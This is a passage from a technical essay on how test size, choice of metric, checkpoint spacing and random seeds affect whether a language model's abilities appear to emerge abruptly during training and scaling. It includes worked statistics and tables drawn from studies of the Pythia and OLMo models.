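A test with 100 questions can only measure accuracy in steps of 1%. A model that gets 30% of its tokens right (p = 0.3) answers 0.243% of five-token questions correctly, so its probability of scoring zero on such a test is (1 − 0.00243)^100, or 78%.

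A score of zero is even less informative, because a model that gets half of every answer right can score zero, just like one that gets nothing right. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with an accuracy of up to 3%, by the bound for zero successes. For five-token answers, that corresponds to a per-token accuracy p of 0.49.

In a training-dynamics study, the size of the test influences when a skill seems to appear. The chance of at least one correct answer reaches 50% when p is 0.37 on a test of 100 questions, but when p is only 0.15 on a test of 10,000, which may be thousands of steps earlier. Two teams that evaluate the same checkpoints with tests of different sizes could honestly report that the same skill appeared at different steps.

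Adding more questions solves the problem if they are easy to generate, as arithmetic questions are. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more of them, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires about 1,230 questions at p = 0.3 and about 300,000 at p = 0.1. Few benchmarks could be extended to 300,000 questions.

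### Sampling until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking the model the same question many times. The method, PassUntil, draws random answers until r of them are correct and records the number of attempts, K. The estimated success rate is r/K, so one success after 40,000 attempts gives 0.000025. In principle, the method can measure any rate above zero, however few questions the test contains. In practice, the researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if they hadn't reached it.

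Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 10⁻⁵, and the rates rose steadily with size. If p is the probability of getting each token right and −log p follows a power law in the parameter count N, then plotting log(−log(accuracy)) against log N gives a straight line, and the length of the answer only shifts it. On three tasks, the measured rates lay close to such a line.

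Hu and colleagues used the smaller models to predict the largest model's performance, with good but uneven results. In the result featured in the abstract, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for one series on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and the model achieved 5.990%. The same method's other three predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%.

An estimate from a single success is very rough. One success on the 40,000th attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.06 and 9 in 100,000. The estimate is also biased upwards. With r = 1, r/K averages roughly 11 times the true rate when that rate is 1 in 100,000, and about 5 times when it is 1 in 100. The bias inflates estimates for weak models more than for strong ones, so the curve looks flatter than it is. It is better to set r to at least 2 and calculate (r − 1)/(K − 1), which is unbiased.

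PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing scores zero. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing succeeds after four attempts on average, and a slight improvement is too small to distinguish from noise. For the same reason, in a task where models guess films from emojis, the team removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it". Most popular benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the method doesn't help with them.

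Calculating the success rate directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling, usually fails because a question can have several acceptable answers and the model can produce the same string from different token sequences. For example, it can produce "123" as one token, two or three.

### Does the per-token probability change smoothly?

Everything so far assumes that p changes smoothly, and GPT-3 was a weak test of this. OpenAI's interface offered four models at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The interface did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, at which Wei and colleagues had located the jump in arithmetic. Either a gradual improvement or a sudden break between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters would have produced the same four points, so the smooth curve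 was hardly evidence against a break.

Tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, and this matters more than they allow. Suppose a model gets every token right in half of its five-token sums and every token wrong in the other half. Its per-token accuracy p is 0.5 and its accuracy on whole answers is 50%, whereas p^5 would give 3%. In general, accuracy on answers of L tokens can be anywhere from 1 − L(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, up to p. For five tokens and p = 0.9, the range is 50% to 90%. Accuracy can therefore rise substantially while p stays the same, if the errors become concentrated in fewer answers.

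Training runs provide many more data points than a series of model sizes. In the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the right answer jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The answer was a single token (L = 1) and the metric was p itself, so neither a threshold nor a power of p can have created the jump.

The jump in p is too sharp to be explained by a steady rise in its logarithm. If the logarithm had risen in a straight line from −10 to 0 over the run, p would have stayed close to zero for a long time and then climbed, with a transition width of about 22% of the run. Neighbouring checkpoints in the later part of a Pythia run are only 0.7% of it apart. The researchers also copied attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Copying the patterns of a few components recovered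 most of the missing performance, so something inside the model had changed between the two checkpoints. They measured each task on a single prompt because different prompts jump at slightly different times, so a benchmark that averages over prompts may rise more gradually.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy with a measure on a logarithmic scale. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, it reports accuracy as the percentage of pairs in which the grammatical sentence is likelier, and also measures the margin between the two log-likelihoods. For most grammatical phenomena, the margin rose over the same stretch of training as the accuracy, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The transition is therefore not an artifact of using a percentage, but the two measures rising together doesn't show that it was narrow.

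A transition can be visible even in the training loss, which averages over all tokens and uses no threshold. Barez and colleagues describe work by Olsson and others on induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. These heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the training loss had a small bump over the same period.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions where a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. Performance rose and fell suddenly between neighbouring checkpoints, even when measured as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Scores on ten common datasets were stable, which suggests that the jumps were not general noise in the evaluation. However, a difference in probabilities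 can itself make a change look sudden. If the two answers share all the probability, the difference goes from −0.9 to 0.9 as the log-odds go from −3 to 3, and changes very little outside that range. A plot of the log-odds would show how much of the suddenness is due to this.

Hu and colleagues found that on five of eight tasks that require a model to follow unusual examples in the prompt, performance improved smoothly with model size but faster than a power law allows. Multi-step reasoning can't explain this, because they proved that if each step of a task follows its own power law, performance on the whole task improves more slowly than a power law as models grow. They suggest that larger models may instead switch to a better internal method, but they tested this only by fitting curves. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models had no success in 100,000 attempts, so the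 null result is uninformative there, even though the method has unlimited resolution in theory. With 20 questions per task, the result for the first five is suggestive at best.

### Thresholds in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply to the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same text mixture and plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. For the three main models, they tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

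A lack of resolution can't explain the flat part on MMLU. The test has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 points. To rule out an effect of the metric, the team rescored the two exam benchmarks with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Under both metrics, performance still rose above chance only at the threshold. The team scored the word problems only by exact match.

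This is good evidence against the idea that every skill improves smoothly from the start. It is weaker evidence for an abrupt transition, because scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. A curve can have a sharp onset and still have a large transition width. Loss also falls more slowly late in training, so a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss may take up a long stretch of the run.

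Du and colleagues also explain why LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, where lower is better. On a question with four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average score of 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The score halves even though neither model uses the content of the question, so only improvement below 0.75 counts as learning the task. On the four BIG-Bench tasks that Schaeffer's team had plotted, only the largest LaMDA model beat the corresponding baseline. The curve was smooth because the models first improved by spreading probability more sensibly across the options, and then by answering correctly.

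*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this as a shift in the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how to interpret it against the task's baselines. Edit distance also needs to be interpreted against baselines, because a model that has learned only how many digits an answer should have, or which first digit is most likely, lowers its edit distance without being able to add.

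### Which continuous metric to use

The obvious remedy is the log-probability of the correct answer, which involves neither a threshold nor the other options and is also the most predictable metric. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families, most of them with several training checkpoints, and examined each step that turns a benchmark question's log-probability into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 across the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Converting the rescaled probabilities to Brier scores made little further difference, but converting them to accuracy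 lowered the correlations again.

Much of the unpredictability therefore arose before any threshold was applied, when the wrong options entered the calculation. Suppose the correct option of four has a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.6. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which vary by orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct one. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasts, because the Brier score is continuous and did not restore predictability.

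Du and colleagues point out that the log-probability of the correct answer can rise because the model has learned what answers look like in general, which makes wrong options likelier too. They cite an earlier study in which the correct and incorrect options became likelier together for most of training and diverged only at the end. Someone who looked only at the correct options would have seen steady progress on a task that the model couldn't yet do.

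No single continuous metric is both predictable and specific to the skill. A training-dynamics study should therefore report at least the log-probability of the correct answer, its margin over the strongest wrong answer, and the thresholded score, all for the same questions and with the chance level marked. The first two require almost no extra computation, because evaluating a multiple-choice question already produces them. For free-form answers, where several strings may be right, repeated sampling is the better supplement.

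The thresholded score is still valid. Hu and colleagues object that a smooth alternative doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is often what people care about. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and a bank has no use for a transfer with one wrong digit. In such cases, the jump in usefulness is real even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and add that they know of no study of whether human judgments of quality have thresholds. Their argument matters most for forecasting and for claims about mechanisms. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while exact match is still zero, a developer who tracks both has advance warning of a jump, which exact match alone would not provide.

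### What two metrics together can show

Comparing two metrics is informative only if both use the same outputs or probabilities and the researchers define "jump" by the same transition width for both. Neither metric should be stuck at zero, at chance level or at its maximum.

| Thresholded metric | Continuous metric | What one may infer | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Jumps | The model's probabilities changed abruptly, and the threshold did not create the jump | Whether the jump remains on a logarithmic scale and in other seeds |
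| Jumps | Changes gradually | The jump in the score is not, by itself, evidence of an abrupt change in the model | Whether the continuous metric predicts a jump of this size and width |
| Does not jump | Jumps | The probabilities changed abruptly, but the answers mostly did not | Whether the change goes beyond better guessing or a learned format |
| Does not jump | Does not jump | There is no sign of an abrupt transition in this run | Whether the test had enough questions and the checkpoints were close enough together, and whether single questions jumped at different times |

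When only the thresholded metric jumps, researchers should compare the size of the jump with p^L before calling it an artifact. For example, if the share of correct digits in five-digit answers rises from 70% to 75% while exact match rises from 17% to 60%, the formula predicts a rise only from 17% (0.70^5) to 24% (0.75^5). The remaining 36 points come from errors that used to be spread over many answers and are now concentrated in fewer, which is a real change in the model that the per-digit score doesn't show.

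When a continuous metric jumps but accuracy does not, a study that measured only accuracy would report a misleading null. For example, the probability of the right option might jump from 0.10 to 0.40 while one wrong option stays at 0.45. Accuracy on that question remains zero, but a further shift of 0.03 from the wrong option to the right one would make the answer correct.

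## Transitions that fall between saved checkpoints

Even a good metric can miss a transition between saved checkpoints, because researchers can score a model only at those checkpoints. If a model learns to add and keeps the skill, every later checkpoint shows it, so researchers can tell from even a sparse series that something changed, but not whether the change took ten steps or ten thousand. If the model loses the skill before the next save, its scores look the same as those of a model that never learned it.

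### How much a gap can hide

Call the checkpoint spacing Δ and the transition width w. Suppose that w is smaller than Δ and that the transition is equally likely to start anywhere between two checkpoints. A checkpoint falls inside the transition only if the transition starts within the last w steps before that checkpoint, so

probability that a checkpoint falls inside = w/Δ

The jump in the addition study was 2,000 steps wide. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, the team would have a 20% chance of saving one during the jump. Otherwise it would find a score of 1% at one checkpoint and 81% at the next, and could say only that the width was below 10,000 steps. In general, if checkpoints are Δ steps apart and m of them have scores between 10% and 90% of the way through the change, the width lies between (m − 1)Δ and (m + 1)Δ. When m = 0, only the upper limit applies, so a jump between neighbouring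 checkpoints could be instantaneous or a steady climb that fills most of the gap.

Repeated runs can narrow down the transition's width without more frequent checkpoints. If the transition is about equally wide in every seed but happens at different steps, each run is another chance for a checkpoint to land partway through it. If none does in ten runs, then by the bound for zero successes, the ratio of width to checkpoint spacing, w/Δ, is probably below 26%. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the width is probably under about 260 steps.

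The time of a lasting change is interval-censored, meaning that researchers know only that it happened between two observations. They often report the midpoint, which can be off by up to half the checkpoint spacing Δ and is typically off by 0.29Δ. This error hardly matters when comparing runs whose transitions are tens of thousands of steps apart, but it matters a great deal for claims about order. In Howe's small networks, the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the copying ability. If the same lead occurred in a run with checkpoints every 10,000 steps, a checkpoint would fall between the two events only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, both would first appear at the same checkpoint, and the finding that neither came first would be an uninformative null.

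For a temporary change, w is its duration, and the formula gives the chance that the series shows any sign of it at all.

### What public checkpoints can resolve

The Pythia models have checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. This gap is only 0.7% of the full run, but early on it is large relative to the training already done. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, for example, the total amount of training doubles.

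Many studies use only some of these checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 of the 154, spaced 10,000 steps apart after step 3,000. A null result from such a study has the resolution of the checkpoints the researchers tested, not of the full set the developers released.

Newer and larger models often have wider gaps between checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens and Apertus-8B about every 210 billion. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of early changes in how models turn their internal state into a choice of token, needed several checkpoints around step 1,000. It could not use Olmo 3, which has none between steps 0 and 1,000, or SmolLM3, whose checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. The table applies w/Δ to temporary changes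 of two lengths.

| Checkpoints | Spacing in tokens | Chance of seeing a change that lasts 1 billion tokens | Chance if it lasts 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia after step 1,000, all used | 2 billion | 50% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B, all used | 4 billion | 25% | 100% |
| Pythia, every 10,000 steps | 20 billion | 5% | 50% |
| SmolLM3 | 94 billion | 1% | 11% |
| Apertus-8B | 210 billion | 0.5% | 5% |

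Researchers who train their own models can choose when to save checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used models from Stanford with 609 checkpoints each, including one every 100 steps between steps 2,000 and 20,000. Over that range, the checkpoints are ten times as dense as Pythia's, but they take a lot of storage.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) derives a cheaper schedule, in which the spacing grows in a straight line from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at step 1 million:

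s(t) = 100 + 0.0249t

Later in training, the spacing is roughly 2.5% of the steps taken so far. The whole run needs 222 checkpoints. Spaced evenly, they would be about 4,500 steps apart, with a 4% chance that one would fall within a transition 200 steps wide. With the growing schedule, a transition of that width near step 2,000 is certain to contain a checkpoint, because the spacing there is 150 steps. But by the end of the run, the gaps are more than five times as long as on the even schedule. The growing schedule therefore suits grammar, which models learn early, but is a poor choice for a skill that researchers expect to emerge late.

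### How abrupt are the jumps in Pythia?

Baherwani and colleagues found some of the best evidence for abrupt transitions during training, because the probability of the right answer itself jumped between neighbouring checkpoints in Pythia models. They count a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the right token is the model's most likely one. They estimate the step of the transition as the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before, so for a late transition the estimate can be wrong by up to 500 steps.

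For late transitions, the checkpoint spacing supports the claim that the change took up no more than 0.7% of the run, which is abrupt by most standards. The paper goes further and concludes that models acquire capabilities "through discrete phase changes rather than continuously", but the checkpoints can't show this. The weights are updated a thousand times between neighbouring checkpoints. Even if the probability had climbed in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 900 of those updates, the two checkpoints could look exactly as they do.

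The claim is weaker for skills that emerge early. The paper notes that one of its tasks, completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, emerges rather early even in small models. A jump between steps 1,000 and 2,000 takes up 0.7% of the whole run, but it may have taken half of the training up to step 2,000.

Copying attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it doesn't show whether the patterns changed suddenly or gradually either. That experiment used at most 16 of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. It is good evidence that the patterns matter, but it compares two states 1,000 steps apart, and patterns that shifted a little with every update would give the same result. Repeating the procedure one checkpoint earlier would take little compute. If the patterns had already begun to change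 before the jump, copying them from the last checkpoint before the jump into the preceding checkpoint should raise the probability slightly.

Ten seeds per model size would also allow a tighter bound on the width of the jump. At the two largest sizes, all 20 runs learned to continue a repeated sequence. If no checkpoint from those runs had a probability partway through the jump, the width would probably be below 140 steps, assuming it is similar across runs and the jumps come after step 1,000. Readers can't do this calculation from the paper because its plots of probability over time show single runs.

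An appendix to the same paper reports measurements 100 times as dense. To test whether a short phase of training on artificial data speeds up learning, the researchers trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps. They compared when the skills arrived, using only four seeds per condition, and did not report transition widths. A jump between neighbouring tests in these runs would mean the transition was at most ten steps wide, or 20 million tokens.

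### Skills that vanish and return

To save computation, Baherwani and colleagues located each transition by binary search. They tested the final checkpoint, then one in the middle. If the middle one failed, they searched the later half, and if it passed, the earlier half, until they found two adjacent checkpoints where the first failed and the second passed. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if the model keeps the skill once it has learned it. Suppose a model can do a task from step 20,000 to step 60,000, loses the ability, and regains it for good at step 100,000. The middle of Pythia's list of checkpoints is around step 66,000, where the model fails, so the search moves to the later half and dates the skill to step 100,000, which is 80,000 steps too late, and the output gives no sign of the error.

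Baherwani and colleagues report that the assumption held in their data, which is plausible for tasks as simple as copying. It fails in the tests of Wen and colleagues. In one of them, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved problem whose answer breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Anyone who skipped the middle checkpoint would have reported a change of 0.7 points and called the skill stable. Smoothing hides the collapse almost as well, because a moving average over the three checkpoints gives 54%.

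The collapse is far too large to be noise from the choice of questions, since the test has 494 problems and the standard error of a score near 81% is under 2 points. Some of the other swings were measured on far fewer questions. When a model had to work out from biographical facts which historical figure it was playing, accuracy on indirect questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each figure had only five such questions, each with 200 sampled answers, so a swing of that size may come from four questions.

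A damaged file is another possible explanation for any dip at a single checkpoint. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the public checkpoint of Pythia-1B at step 116,000 is wrong, and excludes every measurement that involves it. A study that used this file could report a sudden collapse and recovery in the middle of training. A damaged file can't explain what Wen's team found, because it should lower scores on every test at once, and the same checkpoints did well on common benchmarks. Even on two sets of film reviews with deliberately reversed labels, the ups and downs correlated at only 0.43. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same reviews did rise and fall together, as one would expect if the model had really changed.

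It is unclear how long a collapse lasts. When the researchers trained an intermediate checkpoint for one more step, the model's probabilities barely changed, even at a high learning rate, so the behaviour doesn't switch back and forth from one update to the next. The checkpoint spacing gives an upper limit, since the collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens began and ended within 40 billion tokens. If such collapses typically last 5 billion tokens and the checkpoints are 20 billion apart, the series shows a quarter of them. The number of reversals in a plot is a minimum, because several more could have occurred between two checkpoints with equal scores.

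This also limits the value of a single test partway through training. A developer who tested OLMo3-32B at 2.19 trillion tokens would have found no sign of the skill, although the model had it 20 billion tokens earlier and again 20 billion tokens later.

### The smallest step that a series of scores can reveal

Even with a checkpoint on each side of a lasting change, noise can hide a small one. Suppose a score stays at one level, steps up and stays at the new level, and researchers compare the average of k checkpoints before the step with the average of k checkpoints after it. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/k). By the same reasoning as for any comparison of two averages, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is

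minimum detectable step ≈ 2.8σ√(2/k)

With σ = 2 points, this is 7.9 points for one checkpoint on each side, 3.5 for five, and 1.8 for 20.

Researchers have to estimate the noise, σ, from how much the scores scatter over a stretch of training where performance seems flat. The usual formula for the error of a test score isn't suitable, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, and a set that is too easy raises every score alike. If researchers have to estimate σ from the same ten checkpoints, the minimum detectable step rises from 3.5 to about 4 points, because an estimate from ten scores is rough.

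The formula also assumes that the researchers knew in advance where the step would be. Usually they don't, so they test every possible position. A series of 154 checkpoints has 145 positions with at least five checkpoints on each side. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives if the tests were independent. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, researchers can divide the 5% by 145, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.58 standard errors and the minimum detectable step to 5.6 points. This correction is somewhat too strict, because neighbouring positions share most of their checkpoints.

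Correlated noise raises the minimum detectable step further. If a checkpoint scores too high by chance, the next one often does too, because the model has changed little in between. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further checkpoint. The minimum detectable step is then 4.8 points instead of 3.5 for a known position, and 7.6 points for an unknown position, more than twice the figure from the simple formula. For the same reason, saving checkpoints twice as often over the same stretch of training improves power by less than the formula predicts.

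Steady improvement can look like a step. If a score rises by half a point per checkpoint, the average of five checkpoints is 2.5 points higher than the average of the previous five, even though there was no transition. A detector therefore has to compare a step with a sloping line as well as a flat one.

### Planting transitions to measure power

When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the noise is correlated and the score has a trend, no short formula gives the statistical power, but simulation does. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* used the same principle when it planted a signal of known strength as a positive control. For transitions, the simulation works as follows.

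1. Take the exact list of steps at which the study tested the model, with all its gaps.
2. Draw a curve without a transition, such as the slow trend in the real scores, and add noise that scatters and correlates like the real noise. Copying whole stretches of the real deviations from the trend preserves the correlation.
3. Add a transition of known height and width at a random step. An S-shaped logistic curve is convenient, and its scale parameter is the desired 10%-to-90% width divided by 4.4.
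4. Read off the scores at the listed steps only, and run the same detector with the same settings as in the real analysis.
5. Repeat this a thousand times for each combination of height and width, and record how often the detector finds the transition and how far off its location is.
6. Include a height of zero, which gives the rate of false alarms.

Researchers should fix the detector's settings before they see which ones find something in the real data. Otherwise, the simulation will estimate the power of a different procedure from the one they used.

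In a simple case, one can calculate such a table without simulating. The next table gives the chance that the detector triggers at the midpoint of a rise, assuming that the score climbs in a straight line and is flat before and after. It assumes independent noise of 2 points, averages over five checkpoints on each side, and the threshold of 3.58 standard errors.

| Size of the rise | Instantaneous | 4 checkpoints wide | 8 checkpoints wide | 20 checkpoints wide |
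|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 65% | 28% | 5% | under 1% |
| 10 points | 100% | 99% | 65% | 2% |
| 20 points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34% |

This detector would probably miss a 20-point improvement spread over 20 checkpoints, although it would be obvious in a plot. When the detector finds nothing, we can conclude that there was no narrow rise of about 6 points or more, but not that the model didn't improve.

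### When the spacing produces the finding

Some measures of abruptness depend more on the number of checkpoints than on the model. One is the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues had taken it over from the BIG-Bench paper, where it was called "breakthroughness". It is the range of the scores divided by the median step. For a perfectly straight line through N points with steps of size s, the range is (N − 1)s and the median step is s, so

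emergence score of a straight line = N − 1

If a score rises by the same amount from each of 154 checkpoints to the next, its emergence score is 153, even though the rise is steady. Suppose instead that the score stays at 5%, jumps to 65% halfway through the 154 checkpoints and stays there, with noise of 2 points. The noise makes the median step about 1.9 points, so the emergence score is only about 36, less than a quarter of the score for the steady rise. If a score doesn't change across more than half of the gaps between checkpoints, as often happens when a model is stuck at zero, the median step is zero and the emergence score is infinite.

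Emergence scores are comparable only between series with the same number of points and similar noise. For training runs, it is simpler to report the checkpoint spacing along with either the transition width or the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints as a share of the total change.

The choice of which models or checkpoints to test also affects where a transition seems to be. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimated where along a series of six models a question goes from mostly wrong to mostly right, then repeated the estimate after leaving out intermediate models in all 14 possible ways that kept at least one. The estimated location could shift even though the smallest and largest models were always included. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) classifies a capability as emergent only for the model sizes it tested, not for sizes in between.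 Researchers with a long series of checkpoints can run a similar check without more training by dropping every second checkpoint and repeating the analysis. If the transition moves or disappears, the full series may also be too sparse.

A fixed threshold for the change between neighbouring measurements is just as sensitive to spacing. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) counts a phase transition whenever how well a network's internal activity separates the classes of images changes by more than 5%, relative to the start of training, between neighbouring measurements. Each run lasted 50 epochs and was measured every five, giving about ten intervals. ResNet-101, the largest network, averaged 8.7 phase transitions on one dataset, so nearly every interval counted as one. A steady drift of 1.1% per epoch would be enough to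 produce this many, but the same drift measured after every epoch would produce none. Jithendrakumar acknowledges that the study tried only one threshold and did not keep the measurements needed to try others.

Two detection methods can also place a transition at different steps when applied to the same checkpoints. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model on 100 million words for 30,800 steps. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they looked for the point at which the model began to treat grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. For nine phenomena that the model got right only later in training, one method put the change at step 20,367 on average and the other at step 6,994. For one of the phenomena learned early, the two methods gave steps 30,000 and 8,200.

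The first method, a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, picks the checkpoint where the averages before and after it differ most. Manna and colleagues did not adjust for the number of checkpoints on each side. Near either end of a run, one average is based on only a few checkpoints and is noisy, so the largest difference often occurs there by chance. This probably explains why so many of their CUSUM estimates are at step 350 or above step 20,000. The method also picks a checkpoint in every series, even pure noise, so it cannot produce a null result without a further significance test. Their other method can return no change, which makes it more useful for identifying null results.

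### Linear and logarithmic time

Whether a change counts as narrow depends on the time axis. A schedule like Pythia's spaces checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic axis early in training and on a linear axis later. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the first 1,000 steps take up 58% of the length but contain only 11 of the 153 checkpoints. The rise in grammar scores that *Crosscoding Through Time* describes, from 128 million to 4 billion tokens, takes up about 29% of this axis but has just four checkpoints between its ends. A logarithmic plot can therefore make a change look well resolved when few checkpoints cover it.

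Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, treat the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition. Their control parameter, the quantity increased until the system changes state, is the training step. They track the geometry of the model's internal activity from layer to layer. This activity settles into a small region in trained models but drifts away in untrained ones. An analysis like this can locate an early change only as precisely as the spacing of the checkpoints allows. There are no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, for example, so a change there could take anywhere from one step to 255.

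Hong and Hong argue the opposite. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter, and found that statistics such as the number of correct words changed suddenly early in training, on a linear axis. They take this as a sign that logarithmic scaling didn't produce the transition. They are right about that, but early changes look sudden on a linear axis even when they are gradual. Suppose a score closes 1% of the remaining gap to its final value with every step, which is an ordinary process with no threshold or reorganization. The score goes from 10% to 90% of its total change in about 220 steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, that looks like a vertical line at the left edge of a linear plot, but on a logarithmic axis it is a gentle slope across more than a factor of 20 in time.

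A claim of abruptness is more convincing if the change takes up a small share of both the whole run and the training up to that point. Pythia's checkpoints can show this for late transitions but not for those before step 2,000, where every gap between checkpoints covers about half of the training so far.

### First crossing or lasting change

Studies often date a skill by its first passage, the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a threshold. When scores are noisy, this date depends on how many checkpoints were saved. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the threshold is 30%, the model has a 0.6% chance of crossing by luck at any one checkpoint. The chance of at least one crossing is 8% over 14 checkpoints and 46% over 100. Saving checkpoints more often would therefore make the skill seem to emerge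 earlier, even though the model never learns it.

Requiring three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold nearly eliminates these false crossings if the noise is independent, but it also misses real skills that last for only one or two checkpoints and any skill that first appears at the last checkpoint of a run. A single date can't adequately describe behaviour like that of OLMo3-32B. A more complete report gives the first crossing, the crossing after which the score stayed above the threshold, and the number of times the score fell below it in between. This requires testing every checkpoint, so binary search is suitable only if a full scan of a few runs has shown that the skill persists once it appears.

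### Rerunning the interval

The best way to find out how abruptly a score changed is to load the checkpoint before the jump, train through the gap again and save more often. For a late jump in Pythia, this means repeating 1,000 of 143,000 steps, or 0.7% of the original computation. Saving every ten steps produces 100 new checkpoints. If the score still jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, the change took fewer than ten steps, and researchers can repeat the procedure within that interval.

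The rerun has to follow the original path, which requires the state of the optimizer (the running averages that determine the size of each update) as well as the weights, and the same data in the same order. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* tested this on three checkpoints by continuing training twice from each. It required weights, optimizer states and outputs to match bit for bit, because two runs that have diverged can still have the same accuracy. The natural test for a rerun is whether it reproduces the next public checkpoint.

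Outsiders often can't meet these conditions. Baherwani and colleagues report that Pythia's original training data are no longer available, so they trained their dense runs on a different text collection. Such runs can show how wide a transition typically is, but not what happened between two particular checkpoints of the original model. The conditions are easier to meet for OLMo3, because its developers released all the data and intermediate checkpoints, and Wen's team was also able to load the optimizer states. When Wen and colleagues continued training an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on randomly chosen data, the model again switched back and forth between solving the arithmetic problems and following the pattern. The reversals therefore don't depend on a particular sequence of training text, and saving checkpoints more often in a run like that could show how long each reversal lasts.

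## Random seeds, averaged curves and runs that never change

Saving checkpoints more often gives a fuller record of one run, but it can't show whether another run of the same design would go the same way. Suppose 30% of runs acquire a skill within the training budget. A single run misses it 70% of the time, three runs all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and ten runs all miss it 3% of the time.

A single failed run is fair evidence that models don't learn a skill reliably at a given scale, but almost no evidence that they can't learn it. If no run ever learns the skill, a failure is ten times as likely as when 90% of runs learn it, but only 1.4 times as likely as when 30% do.

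Most scaling curves have one run per model size, so each point is a single draw from the possible outcomes at that size. Suppose that successful runs score high, failed runs score low, and the success rate rises steadily over five sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. About 57% of such curves would show one clean jump, which could fall between any two adjacent sizes, even though the success rate doesn't change suddenly. Another 41% would drop at least once from one size to the next.

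### Two clusters of outcomes

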